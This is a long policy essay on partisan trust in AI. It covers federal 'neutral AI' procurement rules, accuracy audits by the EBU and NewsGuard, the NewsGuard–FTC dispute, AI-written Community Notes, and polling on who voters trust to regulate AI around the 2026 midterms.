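A president from either party could use this power. DEI is the order's only example of a dogma, and a Democratic president could replace it with "climate denial" by changing a few words. Companies would then have to meet a different standard of neutrality, perhaps with the same model.

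One reply is to use a definition that would suit a Democratic administration as well as a Republican one, as the Department of Energy did. But taken literally, its ban on disfavouring any "viewpoint" protects false beliefs too. Telling a user that vaccines don't cause autism disfavours the view that they do. The department also requires factual accuracy, but its clause does not specify which requirement takes priority when the two conflict.

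Another reply is to let raters from both parties decide. Hall argues that disputes about values have no correct answer to test against, so the best available measure is how Americans with different politics see a model's answers. This would take the judgment away from both officials and companies. Based on Stray and colleagues' experiment, an agency could write a contract that requires approval from liberals and conservatives to be nearly equal and above some minimum. The minimum matters because both sides in that experiment approved of Grok's default answers almost equally, but neither liked them much.

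Even with raters, someone has to choose the questions, though an agency could let each party's nominees choose half. Large surveys are expensive. Public opinion also changes, so a model could fail next year with the same answers that passed this year. The biggest weakness is on factual questions, where raters may penalize a true statement that embarrasses their party. A panel from both parties is therefore a promising way to judge answers about school vouchers, but it is poorly suited to questions about vaccine safety.

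Hall's proposal for outside certification avoids some of this difficulty. Independent organisations would check how clearly a company explains when its model stays neutral, when it states a conclusion and how it handles uncertainty, but would not certify any particular answer as neutral. The order already allows companies to comply with its ban on partisan judgments through disclosure, so agencies could adopt this approach without a new law. Buyers would learn what a company was trying to do but would still need to test whether it had succeeded.

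### What political distrust has changed

Conservative distrust of AI companies has changed the government's terms for buying models. The order takes its title and examples from complaints about "woke AI", and departments have since written versions of it into their contracts. But politicians seem to have driven this change more than voters. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to trust AI to make unbiased decisions. They may have been more distrustful before the order, but it probably did not reassure many of them, because few people follow government purchasing closely.

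Political pressure probably also led companies to measure slant more openly. Hall writes that OpenAI and Anthropic released their studies under pressure from policymakers and the public. Both companies also had commercial reasons, since they sell to people of all parties.

There is much less evidence that the pressure has changed the answers. Brookings found no meaningful shift to the right among mainstream assistants other than Grok, and the Post found that GPT-5.5 still gave mostly left-leaning answers eleven months after the order. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, had his own reasons to change it. When a user asked Grok in July 2025 to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised a fix, and the version released the next day named low birth rates instead.

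GSA's retreat shows that objections can also weaken a neutrality rule. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the groups that joined EPIC's protest, thought the final clause left less room for "political weaponization". He still worried that an official could use its wording about accuracy and objectivity to pressure a company.

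So far, it is only a prediction that an agency will use a neutrality test to punish a company for its politics. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic shows that officials are willing to punish an AI supplier, but they used supply-chain laws, not the neutrality rule. Misuse of a test would be harder to detect if the test were secret. If agencies published their questions and the models' answers after each decision, outsiders could check whether a suspended model had done worse than the ones the government kept.

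## Who checks the accuracy of AI, and who believes the checkers

People keep following an AI assistant that is wrong every time, unless someone tells them the right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on psychology students. Each student first answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, which were so hard that students averaged about 49%, roughly what guessing would give. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to invent facts.

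The model was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. The table shows the share of students who agreed with the model at the end of the fifth conversation, which measured how much this record mattered.

| Fifth question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
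| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had right and felt sure of | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had right and felt sure of | No | 38% | 48% |

In the last two rows the model always argued for the wrong answer, so almost half of the students in the bottom right cell gave up a correct answer when a model that had already misled them four times argued against it. The ten-point difference in that row could easily be chance, because with only about 45 people in each group the margin of error is about 20 points. Jones and colleagues found that trust started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes. Even students who noticed that the model was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them.

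The model's task in this experiment was to persuade, which usually isn't an ordinary assistant's task, but people who use ordinary assistants probably need feedback too. For someone who asks about a war or a candidate and can't check the answer, a published accuracy study is the closest thing to feedback. It is weaker feedback because it measures the assistant's average accuracy, not the accuracy of the answer she received, and it helps only if she believes whoever ran the study.

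### Two ways to measure accuracy

One way to check the accuracy of AI assistants is to ask them ordinary questions about the news and have journalists grade the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, did this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, including NPR in the United States, graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Most headlines used the 45% figure, which is more than twice the share of answers with major inaccuracies.

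NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether AI assistants repeat falsehoods that are already circulating. Its auditors put each of ten false claims to an assistant in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. In August 2025, ten leading assistants repeated the false claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier.

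As the share of prompts that drew a false answer rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, the share that the assistants declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share on which they rejected the false claim therefore also rose, from 51% (100 − 18 − 31) to 65% (100 − 35). Whether this is progress depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

NewsGuard's 35% also doesn't measure how often an ordinary user gets a false answer, because two-thirds of the prompts push the assistant towards the falsehood. Each assistant answered 30 prompts, which is too few to rank them finely. Claude gave three false answers (10%) and Gemini gave five (17%). The companies have since replaced all these models, so both sets of figures are better evidence about the methods than about today's assistants.

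A suspicious reader could object to both methods. The EBU's members judged how well AI assistants handled news while competing with them for the same audience. NewsGuard sells data on false claims to AI companies, so bad results help advertise its product. It also chooses which claims to test, and someone who thinks it mostly picks falsehoods popular on the right could reject its scores while accepting that every claim on the list is false.

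### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has accused NewsGuard of political bias in its news ratings, though not in its AI audits. Advertisers use the ratings to keep their adverts off unreliable sites. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, wrote in November 2024 that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. A month later he said it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass", according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have attacked it over low scores.

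In May 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records on its methods, communications and staff, and on the outlets it had rated since 2018. Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, describes the demand as part of an investigation into unfair methods of competition, including boycotts and other forms of collusion. In a lawsuit filed in February, NewsGuard (2026) argues that the FTC designed the demand to "burden and bleed" the company for its journalism, in violation of the First Amendment.

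Both could be partly right. If rival advertising agencies agreed among themselves to avoid the same sites, they could violate competition law, however accurate the ratings were. But the FTC went further than forbidding such agreements. In September 2025 it let two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, merge on a condition that in effect stops the combined company from using NewsGuard. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, an opinion piece from a think tank that sides with NewsGuard, points out that the first draft did not include this condition. Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, then sent the FTC 14 pages of comments asking for the restrictions to cover NewsGuard.

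The FTC withdrew its demand for records in April 2026, after a settlement with three more advertising agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. It told the court that the settlement had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard" (The Washington Times, 2026). NewsGuard did not see this as a victory. The settlement bars the three agencies from directing clients' advertising money according to an outlet's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the client explicitly asks, which takes away more of NewsGuard's potential customers.

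Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to block the FTC's measures while the case continues, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. Her decision did not settle whether the FTC retaliated against the company, and NewsGuard can ask again. It appealed instead, and in June it told the appeals court that the FTC was restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). At the hearing on 6 October, the judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the company had suffered (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). No ruling had been reported by early December.

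No court has decided whether NewsGuard's ratings are biased, and the lawsuit may end without a ruling on that question. But the FTC chairman has said publicly which political side he thinks NewsGuard favors. Republicans may therefore discount its AI audits too, including findings unrelated to American parties, such as an assistant repeating Russian propaganda. The audits could also suffer more directly if NewsGuard loses the advertising income that helps pay its staff.

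### Do Republicans believe the checkers?

No published survey appears to have asked Republicans and Democrats whether they believe studies of AI accuracy, so any partisan gap has to be inferred from attitudes to similar checkers. Those attitudes suggest that Republicans would be more doubtful. Hegemann's *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* cites a 2019 Pew survey in which 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Journalists graded the AI answers in the EBU's study, and Republicans in Shin's survey were about 25 points less likely than Democrats to trust political information from traditional media.

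Checkers can influence even people who distrust them. Glauser describes an experiment led by Cameron Martel, now at Johns Hopkins University, in which more than 14,000 Americans saw true and false headlines. Warning labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in the false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, willingness to share them still fell by more than 16%. If people respond to studies of AI in the same way, a published error rate would influence Republicans too, though less than Democrats.

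A fairly cheap experiment could replace this guesswork. Researchers would show every participant the same error rate for the same assistant, but name either the BBC or a university, chosen at random, as the source of the figure. With 400 Republicans and 400 Democrats per source, they could estimate the difference between the two parties' reactions to the change of source to within about 10 points. Adding NewsGuard and a federal agency as sources would double the cost but would probably be worth it.

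### When AI is the checker

Some Republicans seem to respond better to a correction from AI than to one from a human fact-checker. In September 2025, Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated Facebook feed of 17 posts, 12 of which repeated misleading statements by Donald Trump. Each misleading post appeared either with no correction or with one from fact-checkers, other users or AI. Participants who engaged with at least one post reacted to, commented on or shared 57.5% of the uncorrected misleading posts. Corrections from AI lowered that rate by 2.3 percentage points, those from other users by 2.1, and those from fact-checkers by 1.0, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

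These effects are small. For every 1,000 times someone saw a misleading post, an AI label prevented about 23 interactions and a fact-checkers' label about 10. The sample was younger and better educated than Republicans as a whole. When Hegemann weighted it to match them, the advantage of AI over fact-checkers held up, but the advantage of other users over fact-checkers did not.

Hegemann had predicted the opposite, partly because a 2020 study had found that AI labels made Republicans more willing to share false posts. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may now see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users. But the labels named no company, and Renault and colleagues found that naming Grok was enough to split the parties. Hegemann also recruited no Democrats, so the experiment can't show whether AI labels bring the parties closer together.

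In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people of different politics to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, another saw labels from Ground News, a service that classifies the political leaning of news coverage, a third saw the Ground News labels reversed, and a fourth saw no label. The Ground News labels raised ratings when they matched the reader's politics and had much less effect when they didn't. They also had less effect on conservatives than on liberals and moderates. ChatGPT's assessments had a more even effect across political groups.

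Despite the paper's title, Ground News raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT did. But averages are a poor way to compare them, because ChatGPT labeled some headlines accurate and others inaccurate, so its effects partly cancel out, whereas Ground News raised ratings across the board. The comparison between AI and institutions is also loose because a Ground News label shows which side a story comes from, which is close to a party cue, while ChatGPT's label is a verdict on whether the story is true. An institution that gave accuracy verdicts might have split its readers less.

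The effect of ChatGPT's labels also varied with politics, with liberals reacting most strongly when it called a headline inaccurate. This political difference was small. The published statistics imply that the labels themselves accounted for about 60 times as much of the variation in ratings. Part of the labels' apparent effect comes from the headlines, because people would probably have doubted many of the ones ChatGPT called inaccurate even without a label.

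The two experiments show that people may accept AI as a judge of other people's claims, though Glauser notes that researchers know far less about this than about human fact-checkers. Neither experiment examined audits of AI. Companies already use models to grade their tests of political slant, and a reputation for neutrality could make those grades look more impartial than they are. Some students repeatedly accepted wrong answers from GPT-4.5, which is a reason to keep an independent check on the model that does the grading.

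### Notes that need both sides

X's Community Notes system tries to earn trust from both sides through its voting rule. A majority vote would let whichever side has more raters win. X instead looks for notes that appeal to people who have usually disagreed in the past. Its algorithm models each rating roughly as

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

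The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without asking for their party, and these viewpoints closely match the left-right divide. It then separates out the part of each rating that viewpoint explains, and a note's score is the helpfulness that remains. The note appears publicly if its score passes a threshold.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. All 80 on the left and nobody on the right find the first note helpful, which is 80% of the votes. The second note wins over 60 people on the left and 15 on the right, or 75%. A majority vote would put the first note ahead. X's rule treats most of its support as slant and gives it roughly the average of the two sides' approval, which is 50% (half of 100% plus 0%), while the second keeps its 75%. (The real algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.)

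AI can now write these notes, and X labels them as AI-written. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The table gives average ratings calculated from their statistical model, where 0 means unhelpful and 1 means helpful.

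| Raters | Human-written notes | AI-written notes | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | +0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | +0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | +0.012 |

Li and Bakker emphasise that every group rated the AI notes higher than the human notes, but the difference on the right is so small that it could be chance. The gap between left and right was also wider for AI notes, at 0.11 compared with about 0.03 for human notes.

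The sources cited in the notes may explain some of this. The AI writer cited Reuters and Wikipedia most often, and also cited the BBC, CNN and Snopes, while human writers cited posts on X far more than anything else. Right-leaning raters may distrust the outlets the AI cited, or they may have reacted to the AI label. An experiment that hid the label on half the notes could help distinguish between these explanations.

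Only 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones reached the status that makes a note public. X lets AI write a note only after enough users have flagged a post, so the AI notes arrived later and collected about half as many ratings, which put them at a disadvantage. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), but the share that would have become public did not clearly differ.

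The system also depends on volunteers to write and rate notes. Glauser reports that note submissions fell substantially around the time Grok began answering on X in March 2025. If people ask Grok instead of contributing notes and ratings, X loses the human judgments that its rule uses.

### Could tests of AI use the same rule?

An organisation that evaluates AI could adopt X's rule by asking raters who usually disagree whether an assistant's answers are accurate, and counting only the verdicts that both sides accept. The result would be hard to dismiss as one party's work. But the rule suits tests of political slant better than tests of accuracy, because an answer can be right even if all the raters think it is wrong.

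Jones and colleagues tested their questions on 90 students, and only 19% got a question about a canoe right. If a panel of Republicans and Democrats knew no more than those students, about 81% of each party would back the wrong answer. X's rule would give that answer an excellent score because the two sides agree, and a company that trained its model to do well on the test would be teaching it to repeat a common mistake.

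Conversely, the rule would throw out true statements that one party rejects, and probably much else. If verdicts on AI answers passed as rarely as human-written notes do, an evaluation with 500 answers would end up with about 90 verdicts, mostly on matters that nobody disputes. The published accuracy score would then be least informative about the political topics that readers most need checked.

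Seeking agreement on how to run the test makes more sense than seeking agreement on the results. A panel with members from both parties could approve the questions, the sources that count as evidence and the choice of experts before anyone sees an answer. The experts would then decide what is accurate and publish their reasons. A test made up mostly of one side's falsehoods would need approval from that side's panel members, which deals with the complaint about NewsGuard's choice of claims.

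Ordinary people could also check the experts' work. In another study by Martel and colleagues, which Glauser describes, both Democrats and Republicans preferred expert fact-checkers to laypeople. But they trusted a jury of laypeople at least as much as the experts if the jury was large, had equal numbers from each political side and had discussed the matter. An evaluator could give such a jury a random sample of the experts' verdicts, along with the evidence, and publish how often the jury disagreed. A disagreement would prompt another look at the evidence, and the experts' verdict would stand unless the evidence gave reason to change it.

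None of this would stop an official from targeting an evaluator, as NewsGuard says the FTC targeted it. But it is harder for critics to call a test partisan when their own party's nominees approved it in advance.

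## Which party's voters trust the government to regulate AI

Republicans used to have less confidence than Democrats in the US government's ability to regulate AI, and now they have more. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, a year into Trump's second term, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats said this.

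That swing is far too large to be chance, because the margin of error on the change is only about five points. Education and age are also unlikely to explain it, because the make-up of the parties changes little in two years.

Pew asked 3,605 adults a similar question in March 2025, and 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US at least somewhat to regulate AI effectively (Anderson and Bishop). The table gives the share of each party that lacked trust or confidence.

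| Date | President | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Biden | Little or no confidence in the US government | 54% | 70% | +16 |
| March 2025 | Trump | Little or no trust in the US | 56% | 38% | −18 |
| February 2026 | Trump | Little or no confidence in the US government | 74% | 61% | −13 |

The 2025 question isn't part of the same series. It asked about "the U.S." alongside the European Union and China, so some people may have answered out of national pride. The rise in Republican distrust from 38% to 61% is therefore weak evidence that Republicans lost trust in Trump's government within a year. The direction of the gap between the parties is safer to compare, and it had already reversed by March 2025.

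### Party control as an explanation

The simplest explanation is that people trust a government when their own party runs it. The timing fits, since Trump had been president for only two months when Pew found the gap reversed. His administration's AI Action Plan came four months later, in July 2025 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), so people were probably reacting more to who was in office than to what he had done about AI. The pattern also isn't limited to AI, since Republicans' trust in information from federal agencies rose relative to Democrats' after Biden left.

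Pew also found that the partisan gap in distrust of AI companies moved by 13 points over the same two years, compared with 29 points for the government. If Democrats had only become gloomier about AI in general, both gaps should have moved by similar amounts, so the other 16 points probably come from something about the government itself. The president could account for more than those 16 points, because his friendship with technology executives may also have affected views of the companies.

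In the 2025 survey, 54% of Democrats but only 33% of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI. Far more Democrats trusted the EU than trusted their own country. This also fits the party explanation, although Democrats who want strict rules could prefer European regulators because of the EU's policies.

Which party holds power explains the gap between the parties much better than it explains the overall level of trust. In February 2026, 61% of Republicans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, even though their party held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Their distrust had fallen by only 9 points since 2024, while Democrats' had risen by 20, so losing power seems to have affected confidence more than gaining it did.

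One reason may be that many Republicans are unsure about Trump's AI policy. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from mid-September with no named sponsor, found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 42% were unsure. Most Republicans (73%) put safety ahead of innovation in AI, but only 28% thought Trump did.

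### What a Democratic Congress could reveal

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. From January 2027, they will control Congress while a Republican runs the federal agencies, ending the Republican control of both that followed the 2024 elections. Voters' opinions of Congress already follow party control. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, found in July that 35% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats had a favourable view of the Republican-controlled Congress.

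If Pew repeats its question early in 2027 and Democrats' confidence has risen before Congress passes any AI law, control of Congress probably affects their confidence. If their confidence stays low, most people may be thinking of the president when a pollster mentions "the government". A rise that comes only after a new law would suggest that Democrats are judging results. With samples of the usual size, a change in the partisan gap of less than about five points could be due to chance.

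Pew could learn more by asking a random half of the sample about Congress and the other half about federal agencies. Democrats could reasonably come to trust Congress more without trusting the agencies more, since Trump's appointees would still enforce any law Congress passed. The clearest test would still be a change of party in the White House while the rules stayed the same.

### Agreement on rules, disagreement about who makes them

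Most voters in both parties want more regulation of AI, whatever they think of the government. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said AI should be more regulated. The 6-point gap is within the margin of error, which is about 8 points. The parties disagreed much more about whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws. Republicans supported this by 43% to 28%, while Democrats opposed it by 50% to 21%.

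These answers are compatible, because someone can want strict rules and also prefer a single national set. At least 20% of Republicans must have wanted both more regulation and a block on state laws (77 + 43 − 100). About three in ten people in each party were unsure about blocking state laws, so many of them could still adopt their party's position.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) covers a February and March survey of 1,330 adult citizens. In a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

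| Poll and answer | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI should be more regulated | 83% | 77% | −6 |
| Balara: protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | −6 |
| *Trump and AI*: safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | −7 |
| Balara: the US should coordinate with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | About −20 |
| YouGov: the federal government should block state AI laws | 21% | 43% | +22 |
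| Annenberg: the government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | −24 |
| Annenberg: Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | 73% | 8% | −65 |

Partisan gaps are small when a question is about AI itself and larger when it is about who should act. The gap is four times as wide on Annenberg's question about "too little" regulation as on YouGov's question about more regulation, though the two questions seem almost the same. A Republican who wants stricter rules can tell YouGov so without criticising anyone, but saying that the government has done too little means criticising a government run by Republicans. The surveys used different samples, so the wording may not account for all of the difference.

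Annenberg's researchers describe AI regulation as the least polarised of eight issues. The partisan gap was 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 for immigration, inflation and the economy. About one in five people in each party also thought Harris and Trump would have handled AI regulation about equally well, compared with 6% or 7% for immigration. But a 65-point gap is still very large, so AI regulation is polarised too, though less than the other issues.

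Voters in both parties may also share fears but weigh them differently. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll for Politico in which 17% of Trump's 2024 voters and 17% of Harris's thought it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters put particular weight on staying ahead of China and other countries. A Republican can therefore believe that AI is dangerous and still oppose a rule that might slow American companies.

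Age divides voters more than party does on some of these questions. In the Fox News poll, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of those 65 and over. That 22-point gap is more than three times the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

### Which party voters prefer on AI

Polls disagree about which party voters trust more on AI, mostly because they ask different questions. In early March, NBC News reported that voters trusted neither party to handle it. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a New York Times/Siena poll from September in which Republicans led by two points on AI, the only issue on which they led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters, though its free summary gives no figures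 for the parties. Navigator Research found a nine-point Democratic lead in October.

| Poll | Date | Question | Republicans | Democrats | Neither, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniller and colleagues | July | Which party do you agree with on AI policy? | 24% | 21% | 55% |
| New York Times/Siena (Rothschild) | September | Which party do you trust more to handle AI? | 42% | 40% | 18% |
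| Navigator Research | October | Whom do you trust on AI? | 23% ("Trump and Republicans") | 32% | 44% |

The polls differ most in the table's last column. Daniller and colleagues offered "neither party" as an answer and 51% chose it, while 82% of voters in the Times/Siena poll picked a party. Many of those voters probably had only a weak preference. The Republican leads in both polls are small enough to be due to chance.

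Navigator's question named Trump, who was unpopular, but this probably doesn't explain the Republicans' poor result, because their share was almost the same in July, when the question didn't mention him. The surveys differ mainly in the Democratic share, which is 11 points higher in Navigator's. People can trust Democrats with AI without agreeing with their policies, particularly when, as Rothschild notes, the party has no unified policy. Navigator is also a progressive project, and its survey took place three months later.

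In mid-September, the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation, and Trump responded by denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. Rasmussen surveyed voters just after this, from 16 to 20 September, whereas the Times published its results on 15 September. Trump's response could have moved some voters towards the Democrats, but it is impossible to tell without a poll that asked the same question before and after.

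Poll results also depend on who is polled. In the Times/Siena poll, Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. If young voters had made up 5 points more of the sample and the older group 5 points less, the Republican lead would have shrunk by about 2.4 points (0.05 × 47), enough to erase it. Polls of likely voters probably also leaned Democratic in 2026, because Democrats were more engaged. Daniller and colleagues found that 39% of Democrats had thought a lot about the election, compared with 22% of Republicans.

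The polls agree more closely on how many people have no preference. In Navigator's survey, 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. Neither party has yet established itself as the more trusted on AI, so either still could.

### How divided trust could damage government

Divided trust in regulators could weaken democratic government. First, people would stop accepting rules they disagreed with as binding. Enforcement would then look partisan, because a voter who thinks the regulator serves the other party will see a fine as an attack on that party's enemies. Finally, each new government would replace the last one's rules, and companies would put off expensive safety work that the next election might make unnecessary. Events in 2025 and 2026 support some parts of this argument better than others.

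Loss of legitimacy has the least evidence behind it. In 40 of 41 local contests on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, voters chose the side opposing development. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that voted for restrictions. So people who distrust Washington can still support rules they vote on themselves. But these votes are weak evidence of views on rules for AI models, because many of the voters were worried about water and electricity bills, and places with a data centre on the ballot are not typical of the country.

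Most rules for AI models would apply to a few companies, not the public, so voters' distrust of the government would affect oversight mainly through the politicians who set the regulator's powers and budget.

How the government makes rules may affect their legitimacy more than voters' general trust in government does. On 29 September, technology executives signed a White House accord that relies on companies' own safeguards, external audits and oversight by company boards. Franzen cites a Semafor report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated language that went into the accord. The companies' role gives Democrats a better reason to distrust the accord than the president's party affiliation does, and Republicans could object to it on the same grounds.

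There is stronger evidence that enforcement can look partisan. When the Pentagon penalised Anthropic, voters took sides almost entirely by party. Democrats' plans for Congress could produce a similar reaction on the right. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said Democrats would call AI chief executives before Congress. Because OpenAI's president donated to a fund supporting Trump, Republicans could easily see a demand for the company's records as revenge. That suspicion would be harder to sustain if the committees questioned Anthropic, which Trump has attacked, just as severely.

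Other enforcement fits the argument less well. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms children, in a suit modeled on an earlier case against Meta. Protecting children is popular in both parties, and a court will decide the case on evidence. If both Republican and Democratic attorneys general filed similar lawsuits, it would be hard to call the action an attack by one party.

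### Will policy reverse with each election?

The 2026 midterms did not reverse federal AI policy. Trump's orders remain in force, and Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that he can veto any law Congress passes. On the morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

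Any federal AI law passed before 2029 will therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. That makes it harder to pass but also harder to repeal, because some members of both parties will have backed it. One template is the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a stronger version in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower limits on state laws. He thinks Trump might sign it but says this is far from certain.

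Policies that depend on the president alone are much easier to reverse than laws. A new president could withdraw the rule on politically neutral AI or abandon the voluntary accord without asking Congress. The worry about reversals is therefore mainly a reason to put AI rules into law, with votes from both parties.

A sharp reversal also requires the winning party to agree on what it wants instead. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that Democrats won with little consensus on AI, because the winners ranged from moderates to progressives. The communications adviser Andrew Mamo told Newsweek's panel that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both become more sceptical of new data centres before the election. Abbott still lost to a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium.

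### AI's small part in the midterms

Few people voted on the basis of AI in November. According to Mills, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that 1% of voters said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. In a New York Times/Siena poll published shortly before the election, less than 0.5% named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Even if every voter in Cygnal's 1% had switched from a Republican to a Democrat, the margin between the parties would have changed by only two points.

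Others give AI a larger role. Chow argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that anger about data centres helped Democrats in key races, while wealthy groups that supported faster AI development got little for their money. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a question about the single most important issue doesn't record voters' other concerns. Someone angry about her electricity bill might blame a data centre but tell a pollster that she voted on the cost of living. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

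Because AI decided so few votes, the election result is weak evidence that Americans chose the Democrats' approach to regulating it. The issue's small effect on votes may make it easier for the parties to agree. A Republican senator who votes for an AI testing law is unlikely to lose many supporters over it, whereas voting with Democrats on immigration could end the senator's career. But politicians can also ignore an issue that decides few votes, even when most of their supporters want action.

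AI may not stay a minor issue. According to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran adverts against technology companies or data centres. Voters can pick up their party's position from such adverts. If Democrats keep running them and Republican leaders keep praising AI, voters could begin to divide by party over whether to regulate AI, as they already have over who should regulate it.

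### Distrust as a safeguard

Distrust can also improve oversight, because an opposition that doubts the government has a reason to check its work. The new Democratic majority will be able to demand documents, hold up spending and, in the Senate, block nominees. It could use those powers to find out whether companies are keeping the promises they made in the White House accord, which Republicans who fully trusted Trump's officials might never do.

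This safeguard works best when distrust responds to what regulators do. If Democrats doubted every Republican regulator and trusted every Democratic one, their complaints would be poor evidence of whether a particular regulator was failing. Pew's figures show that some of the distrust depends on which party holds the presidency. But most Republicans and most Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI under both Biden and Trump, so officials of either party would face sceptics among their own voters.

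Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a warning from the technology journalist Casey Newton that scrutiny of AI may not produce a law. He compares the present with the argument over social media after 2016. Congress never passed meaningful regulation of social media, and judges and juries ended up doing most of the regulating. Hearings on AI could end the same way if Democrats use them mainly to embarrass Trump's allies, since that would alienate the Republicans whose votes they need for a law.
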